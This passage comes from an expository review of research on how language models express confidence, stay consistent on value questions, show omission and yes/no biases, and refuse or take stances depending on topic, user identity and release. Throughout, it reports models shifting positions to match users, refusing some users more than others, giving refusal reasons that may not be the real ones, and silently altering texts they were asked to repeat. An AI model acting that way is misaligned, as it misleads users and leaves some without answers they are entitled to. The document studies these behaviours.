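Misplaced confidence also harmed players' later decisions. In another version of the game, the agent gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players decided correctly 76% of the time in those rounds, and only 86% of the time later, when the agent's wording was reliable again. When the agent instead hedged five correct answers, players did worse at first (66%) but recovered almost completely (98%).

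A penalty for hedging might not eliminate balanced answers to contested questions, since a model can present several sides without expressing doubt. But none of these experiments tested contested questions, and raters may tolerate doubt about euthanasia more than doubt about a fact such as the capital of Mauritania.

### What calibration could mean without an answer key

One proposal is to treat a randomly chosen person's answer as correct, instead of using an answer key. Calibration in this sense is close to distributional pluralism, and researchers can measure it with survey data.

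Like the model that gives every option 25%, a model can have no calibration error on policy support and still be unable to tell a popular policy from an unpopular one. If five policies have 80% support and five have 20%, a model that says 50% every time has no calibration error, because average support is 50%. Studies of survey answers avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions question by question.

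The share of people who hold a view does not measure how much confidence the view deserves. A user who reads only one of a model's answers also cannot see how widely its answers vary.

#### Predicting disagreement

A model could instead report how divided people are. A statement such as "about 60% of adults support it" is a factual claim that can be checked against a survey. Including it would also help users see that many people disagree about a question, even when the model writes about it confidently.

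In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, presented in 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Ni, Fan and colleagues asked models to predict how human annotators would split over labels for the same text. Across 60 set-ups and three tasks, reasoning step by step improved the predictions of ordinary RLHF models, but the kind of reasoning that models learn from verifiable rewards made predictions worse.

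A plausible cause is that verifiable rewards teach a model to search for one correct answer, which is the wrong aim when the task is to describe a disagreement. The result matters because developers now commonly add this training after preference fine-tuning. But labelling texts is quite different from judging euthanasia, and a model may predict disagreement well without reflecting it in its own answers. Liu and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between what models reported about a group's opinions and how they answered on the group's behalf.

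#### Moral uncertainty

Philosophers sometimes use "credence" in a moral view to mean how likely a person thinks the view is to be right. A model might express 70% credence that competent adults have a right to assisted death and 30% that they don't, and word its answer accordingly. Of the possible meanings of confidence on value questions, this is the closest to what confidence means on factual questions.

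Kadavath and colleagues measured a model's confidence by showing it a question and a proposed answer, asking whether the answer was true, and reading the probability it assigned to "True". On factual questions, their largest model was quite well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. A researcher could ask the same about "Euthanasia should be legal", but no later event would show whether 70% was too high. Researchers can check only whether the model's answers are coherent, for instance whether its credences in a claim and its denial add up to 100%, and a model with almost any moral outlook could pass that check.

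#### Stability under rewording

The remaining option is to test whether a model's verdict changes when someone swaps the order of two options, which requires neither an answer key nor a population to compare against. If the verdict changes, it had little support, and a confident tone would be misleading. Researchers can count such reversals on any question.

But stability is only a minimum requirement. A model can be stable if it answers "both sides have a point" to everything, or if it always gives the same bad answer. Training a model to be stable might also just make it stubborn or teach it to sound decisive. One recent experiment tested whether more stable moral verdicts are also better.

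### Rewarding a model for moral argument

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that, as encoded, no action could satisfy both competing duties. They posed each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then judged every pair of its own answers on the quality of the argument.

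The researchers had each pair judged in both orders and counted a tie if the judgement changed. They turned the results into rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and trained the model to write the kinds of answer that won. They then compared the trained model with the original on three outside tests.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed when the options swapped places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
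| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whichever person told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's judgement improved a great deal, as measured by the stability test. It also recognised ambiguity in 19.1% of cases, up from 16.0%. But it was no better at resisting the narrator's point of view, accepted a user's premises more often, and picked the intended moral of a fable slightly less often. The fables are a narrow test of moral judgement, because each has a single reference answer, but they are the only part of the experiment with an answer key.

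The training had mainly changed how the model wrote. Its answers used many more words such as "must" and "should" and fewer such as "because" and "though". The reward favoured words of obligation more than any other stylistic feature the researchers tracked. The change appeared under all five ethical perspectives, so the model had learned to deliver verdicts without adopting a particular moral theory.

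De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the decisiveness and the pliability are connected, because a model that has to reach a verdict needs premises and the user's are the easiest to use. They did not test whether the two rise together during training, but another of their results is consistent with this explanation. When they put four carefully chosen example answers in the original model's prompt, without any training, reversals fell to 2.1% and indirect advice almost disappeared, while acceptance of the user's framing jumped to 29.0%. But siding with the narrator fell to 26.8%, so the two kinds of deference to the user don't always move together.

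The "Base" model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment shows the effect of further reinforcement learning on a chat model, and the 14.3% and 25.5% are not figures for a model that only predicts text. The researchers trained only one size of model, once in each configuration. The model scored its own answers for indirectness and framing, although scores from a larger Gemma model changed in the same direction on both measures. Two variations on the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, produced similar gains in stability and somewhat more siding with the narrator.

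Training did not make all of the model's judgements more stable. When the model compared pairs of arguments written by people, its choice depended on the order of the two arguments in 38.5% of cases after training, up from 29.9% before.

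## Inconsistency that varies with topic and framing

A tuned model can be consistent on one topic and contradict itself on another. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that tuned models were consistent on women's rights and inconsistent on euthanasia, while base models were about equally consistent on both. They also found that large models were fairly consistent overall, often more so than people. Both findings depend heavily on the measure of consistency and the choice of questions.

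### Four kinds of consistency

Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. With translations, the set has 8,005 questions on 335 topics. GPT-4 also labelled each possible answer as supporting or opposing the topic. The researchers then compared a model's answers across:

- paraphrases of one question, such as two ways of asking whether euthanasia is morally acceptable
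- different questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is moral and whether it should be legal
- multiple-choice and open-ended versions of one question
- translations of one question

The inconsistency score for a group of answers is their average distance from the distribution that is closest on average to all of them. A score of 0 means that the distribution never changed. With two options, the highest possible score is about 0.46, for a model that switches between 100% support and 100% opposition.

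They tested large chat models, including GPT-4o and tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi, as well as the base versions of the Llama and Yi models. They also recruited 165 Americans, of whom 84 answered several questions on one topic and 81 answered paraphrases. The table shows inconsistency within controversial American topics.

| | Average | Steadiest topic | Least steady topic |
|---|---|---|---|
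| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

By this measure, the tuned model was about 60% more inconsistent than its base version. Its inconsistency score rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 on euthanasia but fell from about 0.1 to 0 on women's rights. Across paraphrases, Llama 3 was more consistent after tuning, while the other models were less consistent.

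The large models' overall consistency matters as much as the differences between topics. They were at least as consistent as people, both within topics and across paraphrases, and only somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice. Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, found frequent contradictions in GPT-3.5. Tuned models were even more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as national parks. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on these as on controversial topics, while the difference for GPT-4o was only about 17%.

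However, the comparison with people makes the models look more consistent, relative to people, than they are. Moore and colleagues recorded probabilities for models but only a yes or no from each person, so a person whose view shifted slightly, but enough to change their answer, counted as having reversed completely. When they switched to a measure that uses only the top answer, the gap between people and models narrowed.

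### Sharper answers can look less consistent

The same problem may affect the comparison between base and tuned models. Suppose a base model gives 55% support for euthanasia under one wording and 45% under another. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two answers is about 0.007 bits. If fine-tuning moves these figures to 95% and 5%, the divergence rises roughly 100-fold, to about 0.71 bits, although both models change sides between the two wordings.

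The scale that Moore and colleagues used compresses this difference. Its ceiling of 0.46 implies that they took the square root of a divergence in natural-log units. On that scale, the two reversals would score about 0.035 and 0.38.

Sharpness alone could explain the averages in the table. A model that moved between 67% and 33% support on every topic would score about 0.12, like the base model. A model that always showed either 0% or 100% support, and switched between them on only two topics in five, would score about 0.19, like the tuned one. The second model would count as less consistent even though it changes its preferred answer on fewer topics.

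This is an inference, since the paper does not report how often each model's top answer changed. Its appendix shows that the researchers chose the measure so that confident reversals would count for more than hesitant ones. That is reasonable for judging how serious a reversal is, but they discuss the measure's effect only when comparing people with models. Counting reversals of the top answer in each pair of base and tuned models would show how much of the difference is sharpening.

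A base model's consistency on this scale is also of limited use to someone who reads sampled answers. If a model splits 55/45 between two answers, two samples on the same question disagree about half the time, compared with about one time in ten for a 95/5 split.

The prompts also differed, because the base models needed an example question and answer in order to respond in the right format.

### Related questions can deserve different answers

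The topic measure counts some reasonable combinations of answers as inconsistent. The euthanasia questions are whether it is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, whether people have a right to decide when and how they die, whether legalisation could lead to involuntary euthanasia, and whether people could misuse it. A thoughtful supporter could answer yes to all five, but a scheme that labels every answer as support or opposition would presumably count the last two as opposition. The women's rights questions concern equal pay, workplace discrimination, reproductive decisions and sexual harassment, and a supporter can say yes to all of them without tension.

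A habit of saying yes would produce the same pattern, and Moore and colleagues did find a significant bias towards "yes". "Yes" meant support on 94% of the uncontroversial American questions but only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that always said yes would look much more consistent on the uncontroversial topics. The habit can't explain everything, though, because overall consistency barely changed when the researchers kept only the questions on which "yes" meant support. Tuned models were also consistent on income inequality, where someone who wants less of it has to answer no when asked whether the current level is acceptable.

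Paraphrases are better evidence because they should get the same answer. Tuned models' consistency across paraphrases also varied more by topic than base models' did, with abortion and censorship among the least consistent topics. This supports a real difference between topics, but the sharpness objection still applies.

### A preference for inaction and a preference for "no"

A change of framing can reverse a model's advice even when the facts stay the same. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people and chat models on omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting.

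*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 285 Americans and four language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A second experiment, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas and found that the models, unlike people, also favoured the answer "no". Both biases reappeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum.

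404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which a model says no when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem. The model also says no when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help, so it has recommended both staying and leaving.

That is plainly a fault, whereas a preference for inaction may be a moral view, since many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that correcting a model's cognitive biases requires deciding which biases it should have. A developer who trained away omission bias would be taking a side on whether the distinction between causing and allowing harm matters.

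### The OMIT benchmark

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds 218 pairs of scenarios to measure omission bias on a larger scale. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is standing by. In the action version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the omission version, the friend will kill it unless stopped, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the action version but lets the friend kill it in the omission version.

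| Have the friend kill it? | Stop the friend? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suffers, then dies when the framing changes | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies, then suffers when the framing changes | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Dies in both versions | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Suffers in both versions | Consistent |

The paired design separates a preference about the outcome from a preference about acting. A model that opposes killing the deer will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, so its "no" does not count as omission bias.

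Omission bias ranged from 6.3% of pairs in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% in Gemma 3 12B across the eight models in the main test. The larger model had the lower rate in all three families tested at two sizes. In Llama 3.1, for example, the rate was 49.1% with 8 billion parameters and 11.0% with 70 billion. A model with little omission bias can still be inconsistent, as Gemini 2.0 Flash also showed action bias in 22.7% of pairs, the highest rate of the eight. Among five additional models, omission bias ranged from 6.0% in GPT-4o to 25.2% in GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 17.9%.

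These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer each scenario from five philosophical perspectives, and kept a scenario only if at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged 30% on the selected scenarios and 17% on a random sample of all valid scenarios.

Omission bias also rose as the perspectives disagreed more, which resembles the inconsistency that Moore and colleagues found on controversial topics. But part of this relationship follows from the method. The strongest level of disagreement requires three different pairs of answers, and only two of the four possible pairs are consistent, so at least one perspective must have shown omission or action bias.

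Prompting changed the rates considerably, sometimes for the worse. Asking the models to think step by step cut average omission bias from 30.0% to 14.0% but raised action bias from 6.2% to 14.3%. Asking them to imagine the reversed situation before answering raised omission bias to 56.7%.

### Separating the word from the judgement

OMIT does not address the possibility that a model's apparent omission bias is only a tendency to answer "no". "No" means inaction in both versions of every scenario, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100% for omission bias even if it had no view about acting. A third question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help separate the two, because answering "yes" to it means inaction.

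Other studies show that models' answers also depend on how the options are worded or labelled. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in English, replacing neutral A and B options with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Moore and colleagues found the opposite, a bias towards "yes", so the direction must depend on the models or the questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

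Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects in ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Across 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas, Huang independently varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias towards "no" of 0.91, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias. The word itself accounted for 0.70 and its position for 0.21. When the options had neutral labels such as A and B, the model had almost no preference for rejecting what the question proposed.

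OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed the reverse. Without reasoning, it appeared almost unbiased on yes/no questions, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards the option that affirmed the question. A model can therefore pass a test that swaps "approve" for "oppose" and fail a similar test with different labels.

Huang also asked the models to state a decision in their own words, and had two other models record which option each answer chose. Both recorded a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the tested models' numerical ratings of the options. This suggests that much of the inconsistency in yes/no tests comes from the forced format, and that the models often have a more stable position than those tests show.

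### Why some questions are less stable than others

Reversals in Huang's data cluster on dilemmas where a model has no clear preference. Huang describes this with a formula:

probability of choosing an option = logistic((stance ± m) / s)

The stance runs from −1 to 1 and comes from the numerical ratings. The number m is how far a change in the question's form shifts the answer, and the sign depends on the form. The number s sets how gradually the answer moves from one side to the other as the stance changes. When s is small, a slight preference produces a near-certain answer.

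The table gives an invented example in which m is 0.2 for two models, and shows the probability that each model chooses the same option under two wordings.

| | No preference (stance 0) | Clear preference (stance 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual answers (s = 1) | 55%, then 45% | 73%, then 65% |
| Sharp answers (s = 0.07) | 95%, then 5% | Over 99.9% both times |

Although the wording affects both models equally, the model with gradual answers shifts by a similar amount on both questions, while the model with sharp answers reverses completely on one and doesn't move on the other. Moore and colleagues reported much the same patterns for base and tuned models. Fine-tuning that only sharpened a model's answers could therefore make its consistency vary by topic without making it any more sensitive to wording.

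Huang did not test base models, so this too remains an inference. The fitted sharpness, s, ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across the chat models. Inconsistency still depended on the question in models from 2026, though Huang used moral dilemmas rather than the topics in the earlier study.

The formula makes it harder to certify a model as consistent. A test that includes only questions on which the model has a strong view will show almost no framing effect, even if wording could easily sway the model on questions where it is nearly undecided. Similarly, when stability rises after training, as it did when moral argument was rewarded, wording may have less influence, or the model may be nearly undecided on fewer questions.

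### How much fine-tuning explains

Lee and colleagues and Huang tested only tuned models, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning causes these biases. Moore and colleagues compared base and tuned versions, but the tuned models' training data was not public, and the researchers could not trace the difference to a cause.

The most direct evidence on omission bias is the final experiment by Cheung and colleagues. As Dolan reports, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat model showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Centaur's result suggests that the content of the chat training matters, and that fine-tuning alone does not produce the biases. Maier, a co-author, blames training the model to behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot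 should.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The comparison covers only one model family, and Meta used both SFT and DPO to make the chat version, so either could have caused the difference. The base model may also have looked unbiased because its answers were less definite, which would hide a sensitivity to framing that it already had.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a more controlled experiment and reached a different conclusion. They took two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They trained each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect and a preference for the status quo. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same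 fine-tuning data. The same held for public versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

The two studies are compatible if fine-tuning brings out tendencies that base training sets. One of the biases was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. Both base models scored close to zero on it, and their original tuned versions scored 0.53 and 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. On the matching test with valid arguments, tuning moved the two models in opposite directions, to −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the new models kept the direction associated with their base model.

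Chance also affected the results. The retrained models' average scores correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5), and some biases changed substantially with the random seed. A difference between one base model and one chat model, as in Cheung and colleagues' comparison, could therefore partly reflect random variation in a single training run.

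The controlled runs used only supervised fine-tuning, so they can't show what preference fine-tuning adds. Running paired scenarios like the injured deer on the public checkpoints of a model such as Olmo 3 could separate the effects of the two stages. The test would need to include questions where "yes" means inaction and report how sharp the answers are at each checkpoint.

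## Refusals and stances that depend on topic, user and release

A chat model can give consistent answers and still treat users unequally, because it may answer some users and refuse others. Whether it takes a position on abortion depends on what the user has revealed and which release is running. A model that declines to judge abortion may also answer freely on another topic. Studies that discard refusals miss these differences and can misjudge a model's lean.

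### Why refusals belong in the stance distribution

Suppose three models would each support euthanasia in 40 of 100 responses, oppose it in 40 and set out both sides in 20 if they never refused. The first model always answers. The second refuses half the time, regardless of what it would have written. The third refuses in 30 of the 40 cases where it would have opposed euthanasia. The lean is the share of support minus the share of opposition, in percentage points.

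| | Support | Oppose | Both sides | Refusal | Lean, refusals dropped | Lean, refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses instead of opposing | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | +43 | +30 |

Dropping refusals makes the first two models look identical, although one leaves half its users without an answer. It also exaggerates the last model's lean. This is selection bias, because the remaining answers are not a random sample of what the model would have written. A reader cannot tell from either lean figure that the model's one-sidedness comes entirely from what it declines to write, but can suspect it after seeing the 30 refusals.

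In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared real polls on the 2024 American presidential candidates with models' predictions of how voters would rate them. They left out models that declined to give percentages, and they warn that the remaining models may be the ones most willing to make confident forecasts. Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict ratings of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump, so the results for the two candidates come from different sets of models.

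### An audit that varies the user

Timoneda's September 2026 audit covers 7,500 conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Timoneda preregistered the audit, fixing the design and main analyses before collecting the data.

A scripted user sent seven messages that revealed a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, the identities ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and twice asked for a more direct answer. In a comparison group, the user asked the question without revealing anything first. The other topics were Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza, which served as a control with nothing at stake. Each combination of system, topic and identity had 50 conversations.

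GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and scored the positions from 0 to 10. They agreed on the classification of 93.9% of answers. Both judges are among the systems tested, but the main results held under either judge alone. The check against human judgement is weaker. It used 700 answers from a pilot with a single older GPT model, and the judges scored only 145 of them, because they classed most of the others as refusals. For 78% of those 145 answers, the judges' average score was within one point of the human's score.

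The audit counts answers without a position as refusals, so the label depends on whether the system presents a view as its own. "I think both sides have real merit" is a position near the middle of the scale, while "I can't take sides, but here are the arguments" is a refusal, even if the rest of the essay is the same. Answers counted as refusals can still be informative. Gemma refused every abortion question by this definition, but its first replies were long accounts of both sides.

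#### Five types of behaviour

Timoneda calls a system's pattern of answering and refusing its "speech regime" and distinguishes five types:

- A fixed-position system gives most users the same position.
- An engager gives most users a position, but the position depends on the user.
- An abstainer takes a position with few users or none, and any position it takes is the same for everyone.
- A conditional engager also takes few positions, but they depend on the user.
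- A selective abstainer takes positions with some kinds of user much more often than with others.

An average score can't distinguish these types. If the researcher scores refusals at the midpoint, a system that refuses everyone, one that always gives a moderate answer and one that agrees with everyone could all average 5.

The table shows the results on abortion, where 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. The stance column gives the lowest and highest averages across the five identities, counting only answers that took a position.

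| System | Took a position with strongly liberal users | Took a position with strongly conservative users | Average stance across identities | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 35% | Moderate | Selective abstainer |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% | 16% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 14% | 0.07 to 4.05 | Conditional engager |
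| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% | 9% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Conditional engager |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | None | Abstainer |

GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 when given no information about the user. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. DeepSeek's positions covered almost the whole scale. None of Grok's averages fell in the liberal half of the scale, where all of Mistral's did. Claude rarely took a position except with strongly conservative users, and it did not consistently agree with them.

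For every system except GPT-5.5, these stances come from a minority of answers, so the differences could reflect which conversations happened to produce a position. Timoneda tests this with Lee bounds, which assume that switching a user's identity from the group that gets fewer answers to the group that gets more never removes an answer. Only the extra answers can then distort the comparison, so the method removes that share of answers, once from the top of the scale and once from the bottom. The gap between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users remains at least 7.8 points for DeepSeek, 3.3 for Grok and 1.2 for Mistral. For Claude it could be anything from −0.4 to 4.6, so the evidence shows that a user's identity affects whether Claude answers, but not that it affects the stance Claude takes.

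The types have no fixed cut-offs. Mistral could also be classed as a selective abstainer, because it took positions with strongly liberal users more than three times as often as with strongly conservative ones. A system's type can change with the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude became an abstainer and DeepSeek became an engager. DeepSeek's average stance ranged from 1.74 with strong unionists to 9.81 with strong supporters of independence.

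#### Replies before the question

A system may take a side before it declines to answer the direct question. In an exploratory analysis, the judges scored the replies to the user's earlier statements about abortion. DeepSeek's last reply before the question averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both systems then declined to take a position in about three quarters of their answers to the direct question.

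Claude's final replies to strongly conservative users averaged 2.97. Timoneda interprets this as accommodation, but that is doubtful because the user had just called for an abortion ban with no exceptions, and every reply argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. The scoring rules give a 2 or 3 to a reply that accepts a ban with a few exceptions, so a low score can reflect partial disagreement with the user as well as agreement.

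### Pizza, climate change and Nazism

The pizza control tests whether systems that stay neutral on abortion can adapt to a user at all. All six moved towards the user's taste, and the difference in average scores between opponents and fans of pineapple on pizza ranged from about 3 points in Mistral to almost 9 in Grok. Even Claude averaged 4.5 for opponents and 8.2 for fans. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy, not an inability to adapt.

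The control supports this if "policy" means a learned pattern of behaviour, as it does in the audit. It doesn't show that anyone at the company wrote a rule about abortion, because training on cautious answers to political prompts and relaxed answers to trivial ones could produce the same contrast.

The control also shows how much the refusal label can depend on the choice of judge. When the user had revealed no preference, the two judges together classed 97% of Gemma's first answers about pizza and 90% of DeepSeek's as refusals. With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, the figures were 60% and 18%. The judges disagreed about whether a joking non-answer expresses a view.

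On settled questions, most systems' stances changed little with the user's views. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral affirmed that climate change is human-caused and serious, averaging at least 9.8 out of 10 even when the user was a strong sceptic. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly.

Gemma and Grok departed from this pattern on climate change. Gemma took a position in only about half of its answers to sceptics, though the positions it took mostly matched the science. Grok always took a position, but its average score fell from 9.64 with no information about the user to 6.78 for strong sceptics. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. Its average also fell, to 8.35, for users who strongly accepted the science, so agreement with sceptics may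 not explain the whole drop. On vaccine safety, which only one judge scored, Grok again gave sceptics much weaker answers.

Scoring refusals at the midpoint can mislead as badly as dropping them. When Gemma took a position on climate, its stance moved by 0.20 points per step of user identity. Scoring refusals at 5 raises that figure to 0.69, because most of Gemma's refusals went to sceptics. On abortion, the same scoring cuts DeepSeek's figure from 1.53 to 0.36. Reporting the refusal rate for each kind of user alongside the stance avoids both errors.

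Grok also accommodated users on a subject they had not raised earlier. At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. Grok answered with just "Yes" in 35% of the positions it gave strongly conservative users and never did so with liberal ones. The other systems showed no such pattern. The size of Grok's effect is uncertain because the judges disagreed about how to score one-word answers and the trend was not statistically significant under Claude's scores alone.

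### Two releases of Grok

Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 was the only judge for both sets of responses, so the figures for Grok 4.3 differ slightly from those above.

| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average stance | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
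| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | None | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 took positions mostly when talking to liberal users, and it agreed with the strongly liberal ones. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with strongly liberal users and took positions much more often when talking to conservative users. If refusals count as 5, the overall average barely changes, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3. Without refusals, it falls from 5.74 to 3.58.

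The larger fall reflects changes in both the positions Grok took and the users it gave them to. Grok 3 gave 22% of its positions to conservative users, while Grok 4.3 gave them 49%. If Grok 4.3 had given its positions to the same mix of users as Grok 3, its average would have been about 4.45. The change in positions therefore accounts for about 1.3 points of the fall, and the change in users for about 0.9.

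The February data were not part of the preregistered study, and some averages are based on very few answers (only two for strongly conservative users of Grok 3). Nobody can collect more because Grok 3 is no longer available. The shift fits the xAI leadership's stated aim of offering an alternative to assistants they considered too progressive, but the comparison can't show whether the company intended it.

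### Refusal rates over time

Few tests are saved, so most changes between releases go unrecorded. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues and asked models to repeat the text. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

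Refusing to repeat an article is different from declining to give an opinion, since a model can repeat an article on abortion without taking a side. The refusal rates are also weaker evidence of caution on social issues than they seem. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5, and without those cases the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, because GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of articles that were longer than one it had refused as too long. Even so, the drop between the two models is poor evidence that GPT-5 was more open about politics. Dai and colleagues also found that newer models sometimes altered or left out parts of a text without saying so, which the refusal rate doesn't count.

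Changes on single topics were larger. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% over two weeks in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced no change on abortion, and the researchers could only speculate about a link to a Texas bill on abortion medication.

The abortion figure comes from only two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", so chance can affect it. When the researchers submitted one article 100 times to GPT-4.1, the model refused 75 times, although it had never refused that article in the regular tests. They concluded that refusals on abortion probably increased, but that one run per article is not enough to establish a change of policy.

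Differences between companies were clearer. DeepSeek's chatbot refused about 31% of articles on subjects sensitive in China, in both English and Chinese, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

### Refusals by topic and user profile

*Framing the Narrative* describes a test in which models received a short biography of the user followed by a multiple-choice survey question. The 2,700 biographies varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Most of the open models almost never refused. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 29.7% of first attempts, and the newer Llama 4 Scout, which refused 7.8%. Both refused often on Gaza and abortion and rarely on climate and healthcare.

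| Model | Liberal user | Neutral user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |

All three models refused conservative users more often than liberal ones. Llama 3.1 refused neutral users at almost the same rate as conservatives, so in that model liberals look like the exception. Refusal rates also varied with users' race, but not consistently. Llama 3.1 refused users described as Indigenous most often (43%), while Llama 4 Scout refused white users most often (11.9%).

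Claude Haiku's pattern seems inconsistent with the audit in which Claude Opus took positions mainly with strong conservatives. The two tests used different models, and one model was asked for a rating on a five-point scale while the other was asked for an opinion in conversation. Willingness to answer a conservative user may depend on the question format or the Claude model.

Unequal refusals like these can distort estimates of stance. To check for this, the researchers compared liberal and conservative users only on question-and-profile combinations that a model had answered for both. Claude Haiku's gap in stance fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.58 points on the five-point scale. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's gap fell from 1.06 to 0.90. It had given no usable rating for 41% of prompts, more often for conservatives, and the researchers excluded it from this part of the study. Matching can't show how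 a model would have answered in the missing cases. If all of Claude Haiku's missing answers had gone against the trend, its gap would have vanished.

### How comparisons can teach agreement

Sycophancy is the usual explanation for stances that follow the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) traces it to the preference data. In Timoneda's summary of the argument, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user's stated beliefs, so a model trained on their choices learns to agree.

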